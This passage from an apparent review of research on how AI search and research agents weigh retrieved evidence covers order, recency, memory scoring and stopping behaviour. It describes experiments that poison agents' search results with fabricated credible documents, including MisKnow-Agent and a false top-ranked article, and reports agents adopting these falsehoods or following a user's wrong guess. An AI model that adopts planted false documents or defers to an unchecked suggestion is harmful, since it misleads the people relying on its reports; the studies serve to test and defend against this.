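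*Distractor-Aware Truncation* (2026) points out that text may contain the answer even if models use it poorly. Some developers cut out the middle of a long context on the grounds that models use it poorly, which risks deleting the answer. An agent that sometimes overlooks an insolvency filing in the middle of its context would always miss it if the software had deleted that part.

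## Recency: what arrived last, what is dated newest and what memory brings back

Information can be "recent" in three senses. It may have arrived late in the agent's work, carry a recent publication date, or be a recent or easily recalled entry in the agent's stored memory. These don't always coincide. In the renewal case, the agent might find the insolvency filing in its last search even though the filing is years old.

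Each kind of recency is sometimes a good reason to give information more weight. Late arrival matters when the agent repeats a measurement, because a stock level read now replaces one read an hour ago. Later searches may also be more relevant, since the agent has learned what to look for. But when the documents all describe one settled fact, their order of arrival reflects only the order of the searches. A recent date matters when the facts change or when a new document replaces an old one. A recent memory matters when it updates an older entry about the same thing, such as a customer's new address, or when the current task continues the previous one.

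### A false document just before writing

*Is Deep Research Reliable?* reports the main experiment on late arrival. Its researchers built MisKnow-Agent, a system that writes false but credible documents for 100 research tasks. For each task, the system invents one specific false conclusion. One such conclusion is that a chemistry program has a new keyword that solves a modelling problem, and that 92% of research groups in the field already use it. The system then presents the claim as a paper, news article, blog or forum post from an institution of high, medium or low authority. The researchers checked every false conclusion against authoritative sources and kept 5,933 documents that five models with search access had all judged misleading.

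They tested Gemini Deep Research and two open research frameworks, DeerFlow and WebThinker, each with three models. A report counted as adopting the false conclusion only if it endorsed it, not if it merely mentioned or refuted it. Without false documents, no report from the open frameworks did so, which is unsurprising because an agent is unlikely to invent the same claim. With one false document available, an average of 54.7% did. More false documents added little, with the average staying between 58% and 61% for two to five documents.

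The researchers then varied when the documents arrived, using up to three per run. The table shows the share of reports that adopted the false conclusion.

| When the documents arrived | DeerFlow | WebThinker | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| In the first search results | 53.3% | 27.7% | 40.5% |
| In later searches | 49.7% | 38.7% | 44.2% |
| At the end of the last search results, just before writing | 83.3% | 87.7% | 85.5% |

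The position of the false documents in the search results hardly affected adoption. Average adoption was 66.2% when they were at the front, 65.5% when they were ranked by relevance, and 64.5% when they were at the back. Xiao and Yu found much larger order effects, so the effect of rank may depend on how much of the list an agent reads.

The jump before writing could reflect a preference confined to the last thing a model reads before it writes, which would fit all the figures. A general preference for later text, in line with the extra weight that many models give to the end of their context, fits less well. With that preference, one might expect adoption to rise steadily as documents arrive later, but it rose by only 3.7 points between the first searches and the later ones, and in DeerFlow it fell. The rank result also counts slightly against a general preference, although moving a document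 a few places within one list is a small change compared with moving it across a whole research run.

Another explanation is that the agent may find evidence against a false document that arrives early, but has no time to do so when the document arrives late. WebThinker also compresses what it reads into a separate memory and writes its report section by section, so it has more chances to lose an early document. This fits with its low adoption of false documents that arrive early and the loss of its advantage when they arrive late. However, a process that loses false documents without checking them could lose true ones just as easily.

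Differences in exposure may also contribute. The researchers put the documents directly into the first or last results in two conditions, but in the middle condition the documents appeared only if they matched a later query. Exposure alone is unlikely to explain the low figure for the first searches, because the documents would have to have reached the agents in only about half the runs (40.5 is 47% of 85.5), and every first list was supposed to contain them.

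A further experiment could separate the first two explanations. The agent would have to run several more searches after the false document arrives. In one version these would return ordinary results, and in the other they would return equally long text on an unrelated subject. If adoption fell only with the ordinary results, competing evidence would be protecting the agent. If it fell equally in both versions, the drop would depend on how recently the agent had read the document.

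Adoption also depended on the source's apparent authority and format. It fell from 61.0% for high-authority institutions to 57.7% for medium and 46.2% for low. By format, it was 61.0% for papers, 53.0% for blogs, 44.0% for news articles and 37.5% for forum posts. Adoption rates for Gemini Deep Research, which received the documents as uploaded sources, followed the same order by format, but authority had a much larger effect. It adopted the false conclusion in 54% of reports with high-authority sources and 8% with low-authority ones.

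When asked directly, five models, including all three that powered the open frameworks, could recognise these documents as misleading. The researchers therefore tried two defences in DeerFlow that prompt agents to check information. One tells the agent to treat retrieved information as unverified until a primary source or independent reliable sources support it. The other has a second agent check the finished report claim by claim, using the same search tool and polluted pool of documents.

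Without a defence, DeerFlow's three models adopted the false conclusion in 60–76% of reports. The instruction reduced this to 37–57%, the second agent to 20–58%, and both together to 15–62%. For Intern-S1-Pro, both defences together worked less well (62%) than either alone (57% and 58%), possibly because the second agent found the false documents again and accepted them. Checking after the last search therefore helps, but the check needs evidence that the first search didn't find.

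### Whether models prefer new dates

AI search tools often cite newer pages than ordinary search engines do. *Navigating the Shift* (2026) found that the pages about cars cited by several answer engines had a median age of 148–217 days, compared with 493 days for Google, counting only pages with a readable date. *What Do Chinese-Language Generative Search Engines Cite and Surface?* (2026) found that citations in Chinese AI search fell roughly exponentially with a page's age on time-sensitive questions. Neither finding shows that the models prefer new dates, because the underlying search may return newer pages, and newer pages may answer such questions better.

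Fang, Tao and colleagues (2025), in *Do Large Language Models Favor Recent Content?*, tried to isolate the effect of a passage's date. They had seven older models rank 100 passages for each query, then rank them again with an invented publication date added to each. The dates ran year by year from 1926 for the passage originally ranked first to 2025 for the one ranked last. With the dates added, the average year in the top ten rose by 0.8 to 4.8 years, depending on the model and the set of queries. Individual passages moved by as many as 95 places.

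These figures are weaker evidence than they appear. Because the dates increase by one year per place, a rise of 4.8 years means only that the passages in the new top ten had originally ranked an average of 4.8 places lower than those in the old one. The old top ten had the ten oldest dates, so any change in its membership makes its average date newer, even if the model ignores the dates. Fang and colleagues also found that the bottom of the list became older while the middle stayed about the same. Random reshuffling would produce that pattern too, since passages at the top can only move down and those at the bottom can only move up.

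Fang and colleagues' second test has a similar problem. Four models chose between two passages that human judges had rated equally relevant. The researchers then dated the chosen passage 1980 and the other one 2025, and asked again. The models switched in 9–25% of pairs on average. But any added text might change a model's choice when the decision is close, and the test counted every switch as favouring the newer date. Giving both passages the same date would show how many switches occur anyway, but the researchers report no such control. The results are consistent with a preference for newer dates but don't establish its size.

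*FRESCO* (An, Lee and colleagues, 2026) reports what looks like the opposite bias, towards older passages. The study tested 19 re-rankers, models that reorder search results, on questions about facts that change, such as who coaches a football team. Each question came with one passage that gave the current answer and 50 that didn't, all dated. Of the wrong passages that re-rankers placed above the right one, 84–98% were outdated. However, an outdated passage about a team's coach closely resembles an answer, while many of the other wrong passages came from current pages but didn't address the question. The re-rankers may have been favouring similarity to the question, not age. A model that does so could still lean slightly towards the newer of two otherwise equal passages, so the two studies don't contradict each other.

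Adding a fixed bonus for newer documents is a poor general remedy. In An and colleagues' tests, TempRALM, which adds a time score to the relevance score, raised ranking quality from 62.4 to 77.8 out of 100 on changing facts. On stable facts, where the researchers had assigned dates at random, it lowered quality from 60.9 to 40.3. Automatically rewriting the re-ranker's instructions worked better. One version scored 77.7 on changing facts and 61.0 on stable ones.

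### Dates that mislead and dates that expire

A document can carry several dates, and models can confuse them. Oh, Jwa and colleagues (2026), in *Collection-Date Assignment Redirects Answers in Temporal QA*, gave models two versions of a Wikipedia page, each with its true revision date, and a question about a particular day. They changed only the date on which software had supposedly collected a page, which is unrelated to when the page was written. In one case, the older version listed an ice hockey player with the Columbus Blue Jackets and the newer one with the Boston Bruins. The question concerned 16 July 2025, after the move, so Boston was the right answer.

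Models answered such questions fairly well when the newer version's collection date was 16 July, the date in the question, and the older version's was 17 July. When the researchers swapped the two collection dates, the accuracy of five open models fell by 37.6 to 51.4 percentage points across 595 pages. Qwen2.5-72B, for example, fell from 77.1% to 28.3%. The models were apparently drawn to whichever version had a collection date matching the question. A preference for the latest date can't explain the drop, because the wrong version now had the earlier date. In another test, the researchers replaced 17 July with the day before the question date, so that the wrong version had the later date, and accuracy still fell by 29.0 to 39.6 points. Telling the models not to choose by collection date made little difference.

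The newest models did much better. GPT-6 Astra and Claude Fable 5.1 lost between 0.4 and 2.3 points on 128 of these pages, too little to distinguish from chance. Step-by-step reasoning may partly explain this, because it reduced Qwen3.5's loss from 30.1 points to 11.1. But Nemotron-3-Nano lost 51.8 points even with reasoning. Agents built on weaker models could face this problem in practice, since some web-collection tools return such dates along with the text.

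An agent can't tell from a publication date, even a correct one, when the content stopped applying. *Stale-Document Poisoning* (Ahmed, Galke Poech and Röttger, 2026) collected 317 reversals of official guidance in medicine, law, software and platform policy. In one experiment, Qwen and Llama models answered first without documents and then with one outdated document and its year. The document overturned 37% of Qwen's initially correct answers and 30% of Llama's. An instruction to follow the document if it conflicted with prior knowledge raised these figures to 75% and 66%.

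For 50 of the reversals, Ahmed and colleagues then kept the document and question fixed and changed only the date on which the model was supposed to be answering, from one when the guidance still applied to one when it no longer did. The models' answers changed little when the prompt gave only the dates. When it also stated when the guidance had stopped applying, Qwen2.5-72B switched to the new answer in all 50 cases. Llama-3.1-70B switched in 47 when the statement was a sentence and in all 50 when it was a small table. These large models could thus compare dates, but they needed to be told when the guidance had ended. Smaller models improved less.

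Ahmed and colleagues also tested a re-ranker that favoured newer documents. It reduced the share of overturned answers by 4.6 to 10.0 points when the dates were accurate, helped little when dates were missing, and could favour outdated documents when dates were wrong. *From Ranked Documents to Reliable Contexts* (2026) points out that some information goes out of date much faster than other information, so no single age limit would solve the problem either. In the renewal case, the filing's age matters less than whether the insolvency proceedings are still open. An old filing deserves full weight if they are, and a newer one may deserve little if a court has since closed them.

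### Noticing that time has passed

Information that an agent has already retrieved is the easiest to use, but it can go out of date during a long conversation. Suppose the agent searched the court register in March and found nothing. If the company returns to the conversation in September and asks whether the supplier is solvent, the agent can repeat its earlier answer or search again. Without timestamps on the messages, it may have no evidence that six months have passed.

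Cheng, Soltani Moakhar and colleagues (2025), in *Your LLM Agents are Temporally Blind*, built a test called TicToc to see whether agents make this choice as people would. It has 1,864 conversations, from stock trading to archival records, each with a short, medium or long gap before the last question. At least five people judged whether the agent should use a tool again or answer from what it had. The researchers kept the 3,016 versions on which people clearly agreed and scored each model by

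½ (share of re-checks made when people wanted one + share of direct answers when people wanted one).

A model that always re-checks scores 50%, the same as guessing. A model scores 65% if it re-checks in 80% of the cases where people would re-check and answers directly in 50% of the cases where people would answer directly.

None of the 18 models scored above 65%, even with a timestamp on every message. Without timestamps, the best score was just over 55%. Timestamps made most models re-check more often, whether or not people wanted them to. Models also re-checked more in longer conversations, as if the number of messages, rather than the clock, measured age. Actual timestamps appeared in the Qwen3 models' written reasoning less than 4% of the time.

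A general reminder to consider elapsed time had almost no effect. Detailed rules with examples helped OpenAI's o3 and o4-mini substantially but did little for most other models. Training small open models on the human judgments produced large gains, so the weakness can be reduced. The tested models are more than a year old, and a model can agree with people and still be wrong. For the supplier, whether to search again should depend on the cost of a second register search and the chance of a new filing.

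### How a trifle can outrank a crucial fact

An agent that works for the same company over months may keep notes outside its context and retrieve a few for each task. The rule that selects them then determines which past facts are available. An influential early rule comes from *Generative Agents*, a 2023 study by Park and colleagues in which language models played the residents of a small simulated town. It gives each memory the score

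recency + importance + relevance,

with each part scaled to run from 0 to 1. Recency falls exponentially with the time since the agent last retrieved the memory. A language model rates importance when it stores the memory, and relevance is the similarity between the memory's embedding and that of the current situation.

Suppose a memory's recency score is 0.995^h after h hours, and the renewal agent has two memories about the supplier. One, last retrieved 60 days ago, is a note on the insolvency filing. The other, stored an hour ago, is a note that the account manager replied promptly to an email.

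| Memory | Recency | Importance | Relevance | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Insolvency filing | 0.00 | 0.90 | 0.70 | 1.60 |
| Prompt reply | 1.00 | 0.20 | 0.60 | 1.80 |

If there is room for only one memory, the agent gets the prompt reply, even though the filing is both more important and more relevant. The filing would rank first if recency had less than about 80% of its present weight. It would also rank first if the agent had retrieved it the day before, because its recency would then be 0.89 and its score 2.49. The rule thus reinforces earlier choices, because a memory becomes harder to retrieve each day that the agent doesn't use it.

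This rule makes sense for simulated townspeople, whose next action usually follows from what they have just been doing. It suits contract decisions less well, because a fact that matters only once a year may be the most important one at that time.

### Irrelevant memories and lucky lessons

A memory that has nothing to do with the task can also distort a decision. In *Memory-Induced Tool-Drift in LLM Agents*, Dabas, Jeong and colleagues (2026) gave agents notes about a user's private habits and then a professional task. In one scenario, the user likes to skim novels, and the agent has to choose how thoroughly to validate a product catalogue before a large merge. The user's reading habit is no reason to choose "quick" validation over "comprehensive". The researchers built 105 such scenarios in seven fields, including healthcare, finance and law.

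The researchers ran each scenario with no memories, with neutral memories, and with biased memories that showed a trait such as impatience or thrift. They used the settings from the run without memories as a baseline and measured the share of critical settings that got worse in the other two conditions. The neutral memories matched the biased ones in length and format to control for the mere presence of personal notes. Across eight models, 5–12% of critical settings got worse with neutral memories and 38–83% with biased ones. The difference between these two conditions ranged from 33 to 78 percentage points for individual models.

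These scenarios are deliberate worst cases. An automated process revised each one up to four times to make GPT-5.2 change its settings as much as possible, so the percentages are a poor guide to ordinary use. Some memories also shared words with the tool's options. When the researchers swapped memories between scenarios to remove that overlap, the effect fell from 74 to 63 points for Gemini 3.1 Pro and from 43 to 18 points for GPT-5.4. Shared wording therefore explains part of the effect, and more than half of it for GPT-5.4.

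The experiment shows that a memory can influence a decision simply because it is available to the agent. It isn't evidence of a preference for recent memories, because it didn't vary their age. Memory software can make this influence worse. Dabas and colleagues tested three common memory systems and found that they often removed the personal context when storing a note. A habit of skimming novels, for example, could become a general preference for speed. Neither adding instructions nor filtering memories for relevance fully solved the problem.

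Some agents also write lessons from their own work, and these lessons can give a single recent event too much weight. In *Lessons from Luck* (Nakayashiki, 2026), an agent had two tools for a recurring task and a log of the last 180 to 365 runs of each. The better tool had succeeded in 80–93% of its runs and the worse one in 50–70%. If a tool has succeeded in 204 of 240 runs, one more failure lowers its success rate only from 85.0% to 84.6%, so that failure should hardly affect the next choice.

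Nakayashiki had 11 current models write a lesson after the better tool failed by chance. A new session of the same model then read the lesson, the full log and the result of the previous run. It chose the worse tool 11.6% of the time, compared with 0.4% when an irrelevant note replaced the lesson, so most of the harm came from the written lesson rather than the failure itself. The effect was about four times as large when the log didn't say that failures were independent, though a recent failure could then reasonably suggest a continuing fault.

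The chance failure clearly affected the next decision in six models, including Gemini 3.8 Flash and Kimi K3, but had little or no effect on the Claude and GPT models. Using the same instruction for writing lessons after successes and failures, and allowing the model to write that nothing needed to change, also reduced how often the models chose the worse tool, to 3.1%.

### Keeping memories by usefulness instead of age

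Dao, Kathalkar and Eaton (2026), in *Weighted Memory Tree*, propose a memory system in which the passage of time alone has no effect. It arranges an agent's work as a tree of tasks, subtasks and actions, and gives each item a score between 0 and 1. Successful actions get a higher score than failed ones. Before each step, a language model selects items for the context, taking both their scores and their relevance into account. An item that was eligible but not selected has its score multiplied by

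ρ^min(m, M),

where ρ is a fixed number no greater than 1, m is how many times in a row the model has passed the item over, and M is a cap. If ρ is 0.9 and M is at least 3, three misses in a row multiply the score by 0.9, then 0.81, then 0.73, which leaves about 53% of it. The system replaces finished branches with summaries and hides branches with low scores, but it keeps the full record.

On 127 GAIA questions that needed no attached files, three small models scored an average of 10 percentage points higher with this system than with their complete history in the context (17, 11 and 10 more correct answers). They also processed about a third fewer input tokens. A similar tree without scores didn't improve results as consistently, so the scores probably contributed. But the system started each question with an empty memory, so the test doesn't show whether it would preserve an important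 fact for months.

The design could still lose the insolvency filing. If the agent spends many steps on delivery times, the model may repeatedly pass over the filing, and the filing's score will fall much as it would with age. Scoring by success creates another risk. A search that returns fifty reviews counts as a success, while a failed attempt to open the court register gets a lower score. Dao and colleagues keep some failures as warnings against repeating them, but the agent should remember this one because nobody has yet checked whether the supplier is solvent.

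## The first results: how order and earlier work steer a search

An agent's first search results can influence its later searches, because the agent writes its next query after reading them. Xiao and colleagues observed this when they tested a public research agent. Each pair of runs began with the same query and pool of documents, but one run ranked documents that supported a claim higher, and the other ranked documents that opposed it higher. By the fourth search, the agent's queries differed in 63.9% of pairs, and the sequence of documents in 75.0%. The researchers' software selected the documents, so this doesn't show that agents trust rank. But the software reused the model's earlier response whenever the input was identical, so the queries could differ only because the agent had read different text.

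Xiao and Yu studied such early influences in more detail by testing ten models, including Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol, in 1,000 small invented worlds. Each world has 19 to 29 short documents about fictional people and events. The agent has a keyword search that returns up to three documents, each with a title and a nine-word snippet, and a reader that opens one document at a time. Every search and opened document counts towards a fixed budget. In separate experiments, they changed the order of the first results, the record of earlier work and the user's initial guess.

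### Swapping the first two results

In one world, the agent has to find out who directed the Stellenbrook Symposium in 2003, and the right answer is Ines Ashdown. Of the 20 documents, three name Ashdown, two name Maren Morrow and 15 are irrelevant. The first search always returns the same three documents: a symposium bulletin that names Morrow, a set of recollections that names Ashdown, and a page about someone else. The bulletin comes first in one run and the recollections in the other. The agent can make three calls, enough to search once and open both the bulletin and the recollections. In one run, Claude Haiku 4.5 did that, reported that the sources conflicted and declined to choose.

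Putting the document with the wrong answer first raised the share of wrong answers by 7.6 to 66 percentage points in nine models. The table leaves out the tenth, Claude Fable 5, because many of its runs are missing. The last two columns cover only runs in which the document with the wrong answer came first.

| Model | Rise in wrong answers (points) | Rise with all evidence supplied (points) | Opened the document with the right answer | Wrong after opening it |
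|---|---|---|---|---|
| MiniMax M2.5 | 66.0 | 0.5 | 91% | 66% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 45.5 | 0.0 | 97% | 69% |
| Qwen3-Next | 34.5 | 7.5 | 80% | 22% |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 33.0 | −1.0 | 99% | 41% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 26.0 | 0.0 | 29% | 0% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 21.3 | 0.5 | 88% | 12% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 16.5 | 0.0 | 95% | 16% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 15.0 | 0.0 | 83% | 34% |
| GLM-5 | 7.6 | 0.0 | 96% | 4% |

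Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol went wrong in different ways. Opus 5 usually didn't open the second document. It was wrong in 43% of the runs where it skipped that document and in none of the runs where it opened it. GPT-5.6 Sol nearly always opened the document with the right answer but still gave the wrong answer in most of those runs. Making an agent open more pages might therefore help Opus 5 but would do little for GPT-5.6 Sol.

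It is less clear that following the first document was a mistake. An agent that opens both Stellenbrook documents has one source for each name and no calls left. Ashdown is the right answer because three documents name her and only two name Morrow, but the agent could learn this only by using a call to search again. With the evidence tied, choosing the first name is no worse than choosing the second, although the agent could also decline to choose, as Haiku 4.5 did. The experiment is strong evidence that order breaks ties, but weaker evidence that order outweighs better information.

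The same problem affects the comparison in the third column. The researchers gave the models all five relevant documents in full, so the models didn't have to search, and varied which document came first. Order had no detectable effect on nine of the ten models, and Xiao and Yu suggest that it matters more when an agent has to search. But the models could also see that three of the five documents agreed, so the evidence was no longer evenly split. Supplying only the two documents from the first page would be a fairer comparison. A model that gave few wrong answers also didn't always give many right ones. GLM-5 declined to choose in 140 of 200 runs with the wrong document first and in 127 with the right one first.

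### Continuing down a dead end

In the second experiment, the agent's context already contained a record of earlier searches. In one world, the agent has to find which organisation the curator of the Norwick Trials founded. Four documents lead to the answer: the curator came from the Halcyon Observatory delegation, Dagny Hollman led that delegation and was the curator, Hollman left in 1951 to start an organisation in Harrowgate, and a founding record identifies it as Cobalt Laboratories. Another trail leads from the organising committee through Ilsa Kalvane to a company called Meridian Analytics, but it has no connection to the answer.

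Xiao and Yu filled the context with up to ten searches along the second trail. A control record contained ten searches that returned irrelevant documents and had almost the same total length. The agent could then make 12 calls of its own. They counted a change of strategy if at least one of the agent's searches returned mostly documents from the right trail.

Qwen3-Next changed strategy in 100% of runs with no earlier record, 87% after the irrelevant searches and 23.5% after the dead-end searches. A long record accounts for 13 points of the drop, and the dead-end content for the other 63.5. Just two dead-end searches caused a large drop. In seven other models, the dead-end content reduced changes of strategy by 3.6 to 17.4 points. It had no effect on MiniMax M2.5, the model most affected by the order of results, so weakness on one test is a poor predictor of weakness on the other.

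Xiao and Yu call this a sunk-cost effect, after people's tendency to continue a failing project because they have already invested in it. Psychologists have linked that tendency to a feeling of personal responsibility. The agents' behaviour looks different, because whether the prompt described the earlier work as the agent's own or as another assistant's had no detectable effect. Availability is a simpler explanation, since the record fills the context with names such as Kalvane, and agents often take query words from text they have already retrieved.

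These records were artificial, and an agent that changes strategy may still get the answer wrong. In a further test, agents did all the searching themselves, but the tool favoured the dead-end trail for the first five searches. Qwen3-Next went on to a sixth search in only 12.5% of runs. In those runs, of which there were only 25, it found the right trail 96% of the time. Opus 5 reached a sixth search in almost every run and found the right trail in 85% of them. Qwen3-Next's main problem in this test was therefore stopping too soon.

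### Checking a user's wrong guess

In the third experiment, the agent answered questions such as who wrote the Tannerholt Meridian Tables. Three firsthand records from the time name Dagny Vantiel, and three later records name Maren Corvane. Unlike in the Stellenbrook case, a careful reader has a good reason to prefer one answer. In some runs, the user suggested Corvane but expressed doubt and asked the agent to check. The agent could make up to eight calls.

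The wrong guess caused no detectable loss of accuracy in Sonnet 4.6, Sonnet 5 or Opus 5. Six other models lost 15.2 to 43.5 points. The researchers excluded Fable 5 from this comparison because of missing responses. The table shows where the losses arose. Each pair of figures gives the percentage of runs without a guess and then with the wrong guess. The final column shows how much accuracy changed when the system prompt told an agent with the wrong guess to search for evidence against its leading answer.

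| Model | Accuracy lost (points) | Contrary evidence surfaced (%) | Agent opened it (%) | Wrong after opening it (%) | Effect of instruction (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 43.5 | 76.0 → 20.5 | 75.5 → 20.5 | 19 → 12 | +30.0 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 42.0 | 75.5 → 34.5 | 75.5 → 33.0 | 1 → 0 | +40.0 |
| Qwen3-Next | 34.0 | 75.5 → 66.0 | 58.0 → 25.5 | 2 → 6 | +23.0 |
| MiniMax M2.5 | 21.5 | 75.5 → 75.0 | 74.5 → 67.5 | 23 → 45 | −10.5 |
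| GLM-5 | 21.2 | 75.5 → 75.3 | 75.5 → 73.7 | 1 → 25 | +30.1 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 15.2 | 75.3 → 75.4 | 75.3 → 74.4 | 5 → 18 | Not tested |

The two GPT models mostly failed to find the contrary evidence. The wrong name appeared in 79% of Luna's queries after the user suggested it, compared with 14% otherwise. A keyword search for a wrong name, such as Corvane, returns documents about that name. Luna may have favoured the user's answer, or it may have taken the request to check that name literally. Qwen3-Next usually found the contrary evidence but often didn't open it. Haiku 4.5, GLM-5 and MiniMax usually opened it but still gave more wrong answers.

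The instruction to seek contrary evidence helped when it corrected the step that had failed. With the instruction, the share of runs in which GPT-5.6 Sol opened such evidence rose by 39.5 percentage points, and its accuracy rose by almost the same amount. GLM-5 already opened the evidence, so the instruction barely changed what it read, but its accuracy rose by 30.1 points, apparently because it made better use of what it read.

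MiniMax became less accurate although it opened more contrary evidence. Finding the evidence had never been its main difficulty. Even without a suggestion from the user, it was wrong in 23% of the runs in which it opened the firsthand records. The instruction may also have backfired. If MiniMax already favoured Vantiel, looking for evidence against that answer would have led it to the later records that name Corvane. The researchers did not test this explanation, which would gain support if the new errors came mostly from runs in which MiniMax had already read the firsthand records.

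A second instruction told agents to open at least one source for each candidate answer they had seen. It raised accuracy by 16.5 points for Luna, 21.0 for Sol, 11.2 for GLM-5 and only 1.5 for Qwen3-Next, but lowered it by 12.5 for MiniMax. This instruction can't help an agent that has seen only one candidate. The wrong guess hadn't harmed Sonnet 4.6, and neither instruction changed its accuracy much.

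Users are sometimes right, and a correct guess raised accuracy by 2.0 to 30.5 points. Luna gained the most from correct guesses and lost the most from wrong ones. If p is the probability that the user's guess is right, Luna benefits on average when

30.5p > 43.5(1 − p),

that is, when p is above about 0.59. Following the user's lead can therefore pay off with a well-informed user, but it is a poor way to check a guess that the user doubts.

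### One false article at the top

Shah and Ozgur tested agents in a much larger invented web, with 15,476 articles on 77 sites. They asked 587 questions, ran each ten times per condition and allowed up to 100 rounds of tool use. Each search returned ten results, and in half the runs they put a false article at the top of the first list. With the false article, accuracy fell from 65.1% to 18.2% for GPT-5, from 48.4% to 16.7% for o3, from 39.0% to 8.4% for o1 and from 27.2% to 3.8% for GPT-4o. Two smaller models answered almost nothing correctly in either condition. All six models belong to an older generation, so these figures are weak evidence about current agents.

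The models hardly searched more when a false article contradicted the other sources. GPT-5's average rose from 6.45 tool calls to 6.61, or about one extra call in every six runs. Its stated confidence stayed high. The prompt had already told the models to be sceptical and to compare sources, so a general warning was not enough.

One question is about the maximum penalty under an invented law. Several articles give the true figure of $2.5 million, and the false article gives $8.7 million. GPT-4o searched once, read only the false article and repeated its figure with 90% confidence. GPT-5 sometimes read five or six articles, including accurate ones, and gave the same wrong answer. The false article calls the lower figure a common error, so finding that figure elsewhere might even have seemed to confirm the false article's claim.

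People using the same search tool scored 98% without the false article and 93% with it. The sample was only 50 questions from one of the four invented worlds, and each question appeared in both conditions, so some people may have remembered an answer from the first time. Shah and Ozgur use the result only to show that the questions can be answered. Their experiment also can't separate the effect of the article's top position from the effect of its presence.

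### Why the findings on rank differ

Xiao and Yu found large effects of order, but *Is Deep Research Reliable?* found that moving false documents from the front of a list to the back changed their average adoption by less than two points. The studies have no models in common, which may explain some of the difference, and their tests also differ in several other ways.

| | Xiao and Yu | Shah and Ozgur | *Is Deep Research Reliable?* |
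|---|---|---|---|
| What changed | Order of two conflicting documents | Presence of a false article at the top | Place of up to three false documents in one list |
| Results per search | Up to 3 | 10 | 10 by default |
| Length of task | 3 calls | Up to 100 rounds | A full research report |
| Opposing evidence | One document in the same list | Several accurate articles | Whatever the web search returned |

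A tight limit on calls can stop an agent from opening a second document, or from finding a third that would settle a conflict. Two earlier versions of Xiao and Yu's test provide some evidence. One checked the three-call limit only once per turn, so an agent could exceed it by sending several calls together, while the other checked every call. Opus 5's order effect was 7 points with the looser limit and 36 with the stricter one, but no other model's effect differed by more than 8 points between the two versions. In the final version, Opus 5 also left the second document unopened more often than any other model. The tight limit therefore probably explains much of Opus 5's behaviour. The other models' results don't settle whether the limit affects them, because a few extra calls are far from a full investigation.

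Xiao and Yu's revealing snippets can't explain the difference by themselves, because *Is Deep Research Reliable?* used them too. The prompt that generated its false documents required each snippet to state or imply the false conclusion. A false document at the bottom of a list could therefore mislead an agent that never opened it, which may be one reason the document's position mattered so little.

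**Number of results read.** Rank should matter less to an agent that reads the whole list. DeerFlow, one of the systems in *Is Deep Research Reliable?*, keeps the retrieved documents and passes them to the component that writes the report. *LLM Multi-Agent Systems Are Vulnerable to Herding and Runaway Cascades* (2026) found little position bias in most language models when they chose from randomly ordered lists, and more in people. But GPT-5.6 Sol and MiniMax usually opened both conflicting documents and still tended to follow the first.

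**Task length.** A long investigation produces many result lists, so the order within any one of them may matter less than when a document appears. *Lazy Grounding* (2026) kept a document that answered a question similar to the user's at the top of the page and varied when the agent saw it. Tongyi-DeepResearch adopted the document's answer in 9% of cases when it appeared early, 10% in the middle and 15% late. *Is Deep Research Reliable?* also found a stronger effect for late documents, but with 100 questions per condition, the difference in *Lazy Grounding* could easily be chance.

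The amount of opposing evidence may matter more than any of these factors. In Xiao and Yu's test, one document contradicts another, and moving the wrong one up also moves the right one down. Many of the false conclusions in *Is Deep Research Reliable?* concern things that don't exist, such as an invented software keyword. Ordinary web pages seldom contain evidence against something nobody has heard of, so a false document can go unopposed wherever it appears in the results. A model's own knowledge can also contradict a false document. In *DeepStress*, Rousseau, Damnati and Béchet (2026) found that agents answered many questions from memory even when every document they retrieved was false. Agents can't do this when the questions are about an invented world.

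The most plausible explanation is that rank works mainly as a tie-breaker. It has a large effect when two sources conflict and the agent has no other way to choose between them, and a small effect when nothing contradicts a source or other evidence settles the question. In the supplier's case, rank within one page would then matter less than whether the insolvency filing appears on any page.

A single experiment could test this explanation by varying all of these conditions for the same agent and questions. The false document would appear first or tenth in a list of ten. The agent would have a budget B of 3 or 30 calls, and m accurate documents would oppose the false one, with m set to 0, 1 or 3. If W is the share of wrong answers, the effect of rank is

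R(B, m) = W(false document first) − W(false document tenth),

measured separately for each combination of B and m. If rank is a tie-breaker, R should be large with one opposing document and close to zero with three opposing documents and 30 calls. If agents treat a high rank as evidence in itself, R should remain large even then. Repeating the test with snippets that reveal nothing would show how much of the effect depends on them.

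### Stopping at the first good answer

Early results do more harm when the agent stops before finding anything that could correct them. *CAVEAT* (2026) tested agents that shop online. In all 50 runs that GPT-5.6 Sol failed on the hard tasks, it stopped on the first of 88 pages. It bought a product that met the user's requirements, but the best one was on a later page. Stopping after a few acceptable options can be sensible if the first page is a fair sample, but a shop that controls the order can fill that page with whatever it wants to sell.

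The 50 runs are all failures, so they don't show how often agents stop too soon. *CAVEAT* also found that agents searched more widely in successful runs, but that they often said they had searched enough whether the run succeeded or failed. Such statements are therefore a poor sign that a search is complete.

*DRNOISE* (2026) offers a stricter criterion. Let A(H_t) be the set of answers that fit the true facts the agent has retrieved after t searches. Those facts settle the question when

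|A(H_t)| = 1,

meaning that only one answer remains possible. Ten favourable reviews leave both "solvent" and "insolvent" in the set, however much they agree with each other. A current entry in the court register would leave only one. Researchers can apply this criterion in a test because they know which facts are true. An agent on the open web has to judge that for itself, and a question about an uncertain future may never reach a single answer.

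Agents often answer before they have enough evidence. *DoGBench* (2026) cites another benchmark, SeekBench, in which search agents trained by reinforcement learning did so in 76.5% of runs. It also cites evidence that models may stop after a certain number of turns instead of checking for a decisive fact.

Telling an agent when it may stop doesn't necessarily correct this. In *Judged Useless, Queried Anyway*, Qwen3-8B stopped earlier when it had permission to answer without evidence, but it took no account of whether its searches had been useful. *Search Discipline for Long-Horizon Research Agents* (2026) instead gave the decision to an external program, which checked the agent's work and sent it back to continue. The agent had tended to accept the first defensible explanation after one shallow pass, and a different prompt did not fix this. In one run, the program rejected a result that was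 too close to the baseline to distinguish from noise. In another, the agent searched further and kept its original answer. Two runs can't show how often the extra work helps, but they show that software can make an agent keep searching when it would have stopped.

### Training agents to find useful evidence

Ordinary training may contribute to poor searching. In reinforcement learning, an agent attempts a question several times, and training makes the actions in its more successful attempts more likely. If the reward depends only on the final answer, a useless search in a successful attempt gets as much credit as the search that found the decisive page, and a good search gets no credit if the agent later answers wrongly.

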